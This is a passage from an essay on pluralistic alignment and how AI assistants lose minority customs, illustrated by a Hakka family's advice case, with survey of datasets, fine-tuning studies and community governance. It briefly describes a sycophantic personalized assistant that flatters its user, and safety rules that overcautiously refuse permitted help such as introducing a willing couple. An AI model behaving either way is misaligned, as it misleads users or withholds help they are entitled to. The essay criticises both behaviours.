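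The Hakka family's case is less clear than either of these. Sending an aunt spares the great-uncle embarrassment and gives her influence that she would lose if her nephew wrote to him directly. But if the family's custom would give female cousins less of the money, the assistant's suggestion of equal shares would help them. The nephew might reasonably send his aunt and also adopt equal shares, but he would have to know about both options, and the assistant didn't mention sending an aunt.

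## What pluralistic alignment would have to do

*Pluralistic alignment* means training and governing AI to serve people with differing values without imposing one set of values on everyone. It is meant to prevent omissions like the one in the Hakka family's case. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms it could take, and each does something quite different for a minority.

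### Three forms of pluralism

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, or if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive. Such a model would describe both ways of approaching the great-uncle and explain when families use each.

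A *steerable* model adapts its answer to a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or the customs of a group. The man could write that in his family nobody asks an elder for something the elder might have to refuse, and the assistant would plan the sale around that rule.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would:

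model's chance of giving an answer ≈ share of the population who would give it

Matching a model's answers to how common each view is in a population suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it makes for odd advice. If 5 percent of people in Taiwan would send a relative first, the model would suggest this in one conversation out of twenty, whoever was asking. A Hakka user whose family follows the custom would get the wrong advice the other nineteen times.

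The three forms act on different parts of the chain that leads from a leaning assistant to a changed community:

| Form | What it could prevent | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Range of answers | One-sided advice, even when the assistant doesn't know who is asking | The style of the messages it drafts |
| Steerable | One-sided advice and drafts, for users who state their customs | Users who don't mention their customs, or don't know them |
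| Distributional | The loss of rare answers from the text that later models learn from | The advice that any one person receives |

None of them closes the service gap, since an assistant could describe Hakka customs perfectly in Mandarin. Good advice also has a drawback. If the assistant tells the man to send his aunt, he follows the custom without asking his mother, and she loses a chance to explain it. Pluralistic alignment can't make families teach a custom, even if it keeps the custom available.

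### Letting raters choose the minority's answer

To train any of these models, developers need to know what people in different communities prefer. PRISM, the collection of ratings from 75 countries, records some of these preferences (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In late 2023, participants talked with 21 models about topics they chose themselves, including ones on which their communities disagree, and scored the answers. The researchers linked each score to a profile of the person who gave it. But they recruited only English speakers, through a website for paid online tasks, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings of its importance averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely, whereas most participants agreed that factual answers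 matter.

Recruiting more people to compare a model's answers won't help if the answers are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no rater can choose a religious one, and developers never learn that anybody wanted it.

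To see how common this is, they surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that leaned towards secular or traditional values, or towards self-expression or "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

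Developers usually have a model write each answer in a comparison set independently. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers written this way included one with traditional values, and 30 percent included one with survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. Four training methods hardly moved two Llama models towards any of the values tested with the ordinary sets, but with the varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. However, GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these values but doesn't show that people liked the outcome.

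Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds are in languages other than English, but only French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. A model meant to give diverse answers can also offer only alternatives it already associates with diversity. It might produce a religious answer and a secular one but none that mentions the aunt, in which case someone who knows the custom would have to write that answer.

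Developers can also lose a minority's preference after collecting it, by keeping only the majority's answer. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained a small Llama model on 366 Indonesian value questions, each answered by five people. Training on only the majority answer to each question gave an accuracy of 0.651. Training on all five answers as separate examples gave 0.689, about 56 more correct answers out of 1,468. So preserving disagreement need not make a model less accurate, though this is a small gain in one model.

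### Learning from a hundred comparisons

Few minority languages will ever have 200,000 comparisons. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, test whether a hundred can be enough. They use *meta-learning*, which searches for a starting point from which a model can learn a new task quickly. The procedure trains a model briefly on one language's comparisons and checks it on others in that language. It then adjusts the original starting point so that the brief training would have worked better, and repeats this across languages. The aim is to minimize:

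average over languages of error(start − α × slope of that language's error at the start)

The expression in brackets is the model after one training step of size α. Ordinary training on several languages minimizes the error before that step, so it optimizes for a model that is already good on average rather than one that adapts well.

With 100 comparisons from the new language, a tiny model prepared in this way had win rates up to 33.4 percent higher than models trained the usual way. The languages used for preparation mattered little. A larger model learned French about as well after preparation on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as after preparation on Romance languages. The advantage shrank with more data, and at 40,000 comparisons the larger model did slightly better with ordinary multilingual training.

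That is promising for small languages, but the test did not involve any community's own norms. One of the two sets of comparisons came from Okapi, the project that generated instructions in English and translated them. Reward models trained on the same kind of data, rather than speakers, judged the answers. The target languages included French, Catalan and Romanian, which all have far more text than Hakka. A shared starting point will also reflect whatever the practice languages have in common. If Hakka families differ from speakers of all those languages on how to approach an elder, some of the hundred comparisons would have to cover that.

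### Telling the assistant who is asking

Users can also steer a finished model by telling it where they come from. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's answers towards those of the country's people:

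improvement = distance from people's answers before − distance after

Distances run from 0 to 1, and "before" means the model's answer in English with no country named. The table shows the average improvement, with Jordan standing in for whichever country the prompt named:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
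| "I am from Jordan" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from Jordan | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict a Jordanian's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone made little difference or made the fit worse, whereas it usually helped in the study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4 closed about a fifth of the distance when asked to predict, but hardly any of it when the user simply mentioned a country. The model evidently has information about Jordanians, for example, that it does not use when a user only mentions being from Jordan.

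This may be the right behaviour, because a woman who says she is from Jordan has not asked for the typical Jordanian opinion and may disagree with it. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open whether a model should adapt to such a remark or to the language of the question.

The models did best on religion and worst on subjects such as trust in institutions. They also did best for countries whose values differ sharply from those of English-speaking countries, and improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the adjustment needed was small. This is a problem for minorities within a country, because models seem to handle small differences worst. Hakka families, for example, probably differ from their Mandarin-speaking neighbours in a few specific customs.

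Personalization avoids group labels by learning from the individual. In the equations for repeated use, it preserved far more variety than a shared assistant did. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, point out that predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. A personal assistant would also learn to move away from a custom as its user did, and it would find few settled habits to learn from a child.

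A personalized assistant may also just agree with its user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human feedback encourages this, which can remove pluralism from a conversation even if the model is pluralistic across all its users. If the man grumbled that elders should just be told, a flattering assistant would draft a blunt message. A better one would also mention how his great-uncle might take it.

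Communities could build their own models instead. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three regional models, and none matched GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting people's answers. Airavata, a Hindi model, came closest, with an improvement of 0.031 for India, against 0.093 for GPT-5.4. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Jais and the third model, YandexGPT, each have only 8 billion parameters, so their size may explain the result better than their origin does. A local model's main advantage may be that the community controls it.

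### Fine-tuning that flattened the answers

Another apparent remedy is to fine-tune a model on real answers from people in many countries. Developers of culturally aware models often do this and report that the models then fit those countries better. But Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *Aligned but Flattened* that a model can fit better while losing the differences it should preserve.

They used six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Bolivia and the United States. Each model played particular people, such as a married woman of a given age, region, education and social class, and answered 31 questions as that person. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the answers of 20 other people per country and repeated the test. For questions with ordered options, they scored the similarity of two answers as:

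similarity = 1 − (steps between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale of trust, neighbouring answers have a similarity of 0.67. For questions whose answers have no order, the similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answer and that of the real person it is playing. *Diversity* is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers when it plays people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100.

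Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it also reduced diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Diversity among the real respondents was 37.9. In one version of Gemma-2, alignment rose by about 2 points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander.

A model can gain alignment this way because the most common answer is usually the safest guess. Suppose 50 percent of people choose A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and the model can't tell who will choose which. If it always answers A, it matches half of them. If it gives the answers in their true proportions, it matches only:

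0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Zhang, Xu and Zhang call the resulting tendency *majority anchoring*. Individual people chose the most common answer 50 percent of the time. The untuned models did so about 40 percent of the time, and nine of the twelve fine-tuned versions did so more often than people. The models also used fewer different options per question, between 2.1 and 2.7 for the untuned models and between 1.1 and 1.7 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with an average of 3.6 for people.

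Majority anchoring doesn't explain everything, because a flattened model may not even settle on the majority's view. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "not very much". The researchers think the models defaulted to a cautious answer close to most of the others, though always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their measure. On a question about attending religious services, one fine-tuned model favoured an answer that only 6 percent of people gave.

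Fine-tuning had mixed effects on people whom the models already fitted poorly. For the worst-fitted group of Nigerians, fine-tuning on all 14 countries lowered the alignment of three models, in one case from 52 to 38, and raised it in the other three. When the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, all six models got worse for this group, so removing rich Western countries from the data doesn't necessarily help the people the models fit worst.

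They propose that a *low-rank* bias in training is the cause. The rank of a model's internal representation is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can vary. A model with only one direction for culture might arrange everyone from less to more religious, and could not distinguish two equally religious peoples who treat their elders differently. Training tends to find simple solutions with few directions, which would keep the largest differences and drop the rest. The researchers recorded which artificial neurons responded most strongly to the questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards, and the new set was smaller. This fits the hypothesis, but they did not test whether changing the rank also changes diversity, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

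The study has other limits. The models always gave their single most probable answer, which makes a model with a slight preference look unanimous. But the untuned models followed the same rule and varied more, so the rule can't fully explain why the tuned models varied less. All the role-play was in English, and a model may answer quite differently in the language of the people it is playing, as the question to Qwen about Jordanians, freedom and security showed. The researchers didn't test preference tuning or the largest models, or ask any model for advice. Still, anyone who reports only that a model now fits more countries could be reporting progress while minority views disappear.

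### Groups within groups

Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can score perfectly at the national level and still make large errors about groups within the country. Suppose a country has two equal groups, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages will match the national figure of 50 percent but be off by 60 points for each group.

Models also tend to exaggerate how much a country's people agree. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses a method from anthropology to measure how much of the variation in answers comes from a single shared view. It applies the method to survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models, each prompted in six ways. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, which included Malaysia and Peru, the models agreed with one another more than the people did on ten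 of twelve topics. On religion, the models matched the people's shared view on every item but overstated the agreement. Some of this is unsurprising, because the models were answering for a whole country and the people only for themselves. But an assistant that overstates agreement in this way is unlikely to mention a minority's custom.

Dividing people into finer groups also makes estimates less reliable. If 5 percent of a survey's 1,200 respondents are Hakka, the estimate of Hakka opinion is based on 60 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points. For a subgroup of ten young Hakka women, the margin would be about 30 points. Some groups are missing from the start. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke's model scored 0.916 on Sri Lankan values, its best result for any country, but every question was in Sinhala, the majority language. Although the instructions mentioned the country's Tamils,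 the score doesn't measure how well the model serves people who write in Tamil.

Group labels can also lead models to stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues cite work in which models told to answer for a country gave stereotyped reasons. Letting models search the web may not fix this. According to *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that search improved a model's score on cultural facts but didn't make its answers seem more culturally familiar, and could make it judge people more stereotypically.

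Following a stated custom is safer than inferring one from an ethnic label. "My great-uncle must not be put in a position where he has to refuse" applies to this family, whatever other Hakka families do. An assistant that guessed the man's customs from his Mandarin would have missed them, while guessing from a surname or home town might impose a custom on someone who no longer follows it. Asking about customs, or describing two approaches, avoids both mistakes.

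Researchers have studied this option little. Of the works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 named both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Four of those tested whether models present a range of views, but all four used a general population rather than a country or a subgroup, so nobody has yet established how often the range of views an assistant presents includes a minority's.

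### Rights, safety and the passing of time

If popularity alone decided which answers counted as reasonable, the view that a husband may beat his wife would count wherever enough people held it. A distributional model would repeat that view in proportion to its support. Sorensen and colleagues therefore allow top-down limits on what counts as reasonable and on which viewpoints a model will adopt. The tests for wrongful erosion also support such limits, because they put the safety of a group's weaker members first.

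Such limits should be few, or safety rules will end up imposing the majority's norms. An assistant protects a daughter's rights when it refuses to help her father force her to marry. If it also refuses to help two families introduce a willing couple, it is only enforcing one idea of courtship.

Presenting every view as equally sound can also mislead. Sorensen and colleagues suggest having models indicate how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models had difficulty doing this. There are often no figures to report for family customs.

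Customs also change after researchers record them. The survey behind *Aligned but Flattened* took place between 2017 and 2021, and a model trained on it will reflect the values of those years until someone retrains it. A model that had learned Quebec's values in 1955 would still have recommended large families in 1985. Older members of a community may welcome such a model, but younger members would have to argue against an authority that no longer represents the community.

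### Who decides

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers who want scale and consistency tend to reward one coherent set of answers, and that differences between groups get lost unless institutions explicitly commit to keeping them. Companies have made some commitments in writing. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to describe significant views fairly where people disagree, but to state plainly that something like slavery is wrong. This resembles allowing a range of answers within limits set by basic rights. But OpenAI still decides which views are significant, and it could easily leave out a custom known mainly to a few hundred families.

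Some communities want authority over the data and the system, as well as a mention in the answers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, gathered Māori-language recordings from volunteers and used them to build its own speech recognition. It shares the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use. This arrangement limits outsiders' access, but it also helped to create the data, because the volunteers trusted the broadcaster.

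Some Indigenous activists in Mexico first ask whether their languages should be included in AI at all. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes the position of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist who speaks Ayuujk, also called Mixe. In Aguilar Gil's view, states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but not systems for health care or the courts, which looks like support but doesn't make the languages more useful. Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, says there is no point in having the language in a system "if the code does not belong to us", and warns that people mistake a machine's command of a language for the language's revival. In May 2026 Rising Voices, a programme for digital activists, brought together fifteen speakers of Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol in Chiapas to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI.

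If a community keeps its language out of AI, its members will probably still use assistants, but in Spanish or Mandarin, and the service gap will grow. Members may disagree about whether refusal is worth these drawbacks, and fifteen activists cannot settle the question for every Tsotsil speaker. But a developer that has already collected recordings of the language has taken the decision away from all of them.

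In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang divides this authority into the powers to authorize data collection, define acceptable uses, identify serious errors, correct them and control reuse. Chang predicts that, of two systems with equally good data and models, the one whose community controls testing and correction will have more of its cultural errors found and fixed. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible because outsiders can miss such errors. An engineer in California, for example, would see nothing wrong with advice to write directly to a great-uncle.

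### What a developer should be able to show

Tests before a model's release can't detect slow changes in a community. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that evaluators should record the spread of a model's answers instead of a single score, and should track how models, people and institutions influence one another over time. Chang would count what people do in their language, because a growing volume of machine-written text in a language doesn't show that anyone is using that language.

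A developer that claims to serve a minority community should meet these requirements:

1. **A named group and aim.** It states whose preferences it used, how many people gave them and when, and whether the model should show a range of views, follow a stated one or match a distribution.
2. **The community's own advice.** Members write down what they would advise in real situations. When users ask about the same situations without saying who they are, the assistant mentions that advice or asks about the family's customs, and the developer publishes how often it does so.
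3. **Lasting instructions.** Once a user states a custom, the assistant follows it in later answers and drafts, and still mentions a serious drawback when the user would prefer agreement.
4. **No hidden labels.** Users can see, correct and delete anything the assistant has assumed about their background.
5. **Scores for subgroups.** Results for minorities, women and younger people appear beside the average, with margins of error. Diversity appears beside alignment, and both beside the figures for real people.
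6. **Equal service.** The same tasks, including spoken ones, succeed about as often in the minority language as in the majority one, at a similar cost and speed.
7. **Equal protection.** Answers about violence, coercion and legal rights are equally protective in every language and for every stated background.
8. **Power to refuse.** The community can decline to take part, withdraw its data and demand corrections. Women and younger members share in these decisions, and a public record shows how long each correction took.
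9. **An expiry date.** The developer collects preferences again every few years and checks whether the model's answers have followed the change.
10. **Monitoring over years.** Independent researchers, with people's consent, follow users' unaided speech and writing, the language they use at home and whom they ask for advice. They compare heavy users with light ones and report to the community first. The developer agrees in advance what size of change would oblige it to alter or withdraw the product.
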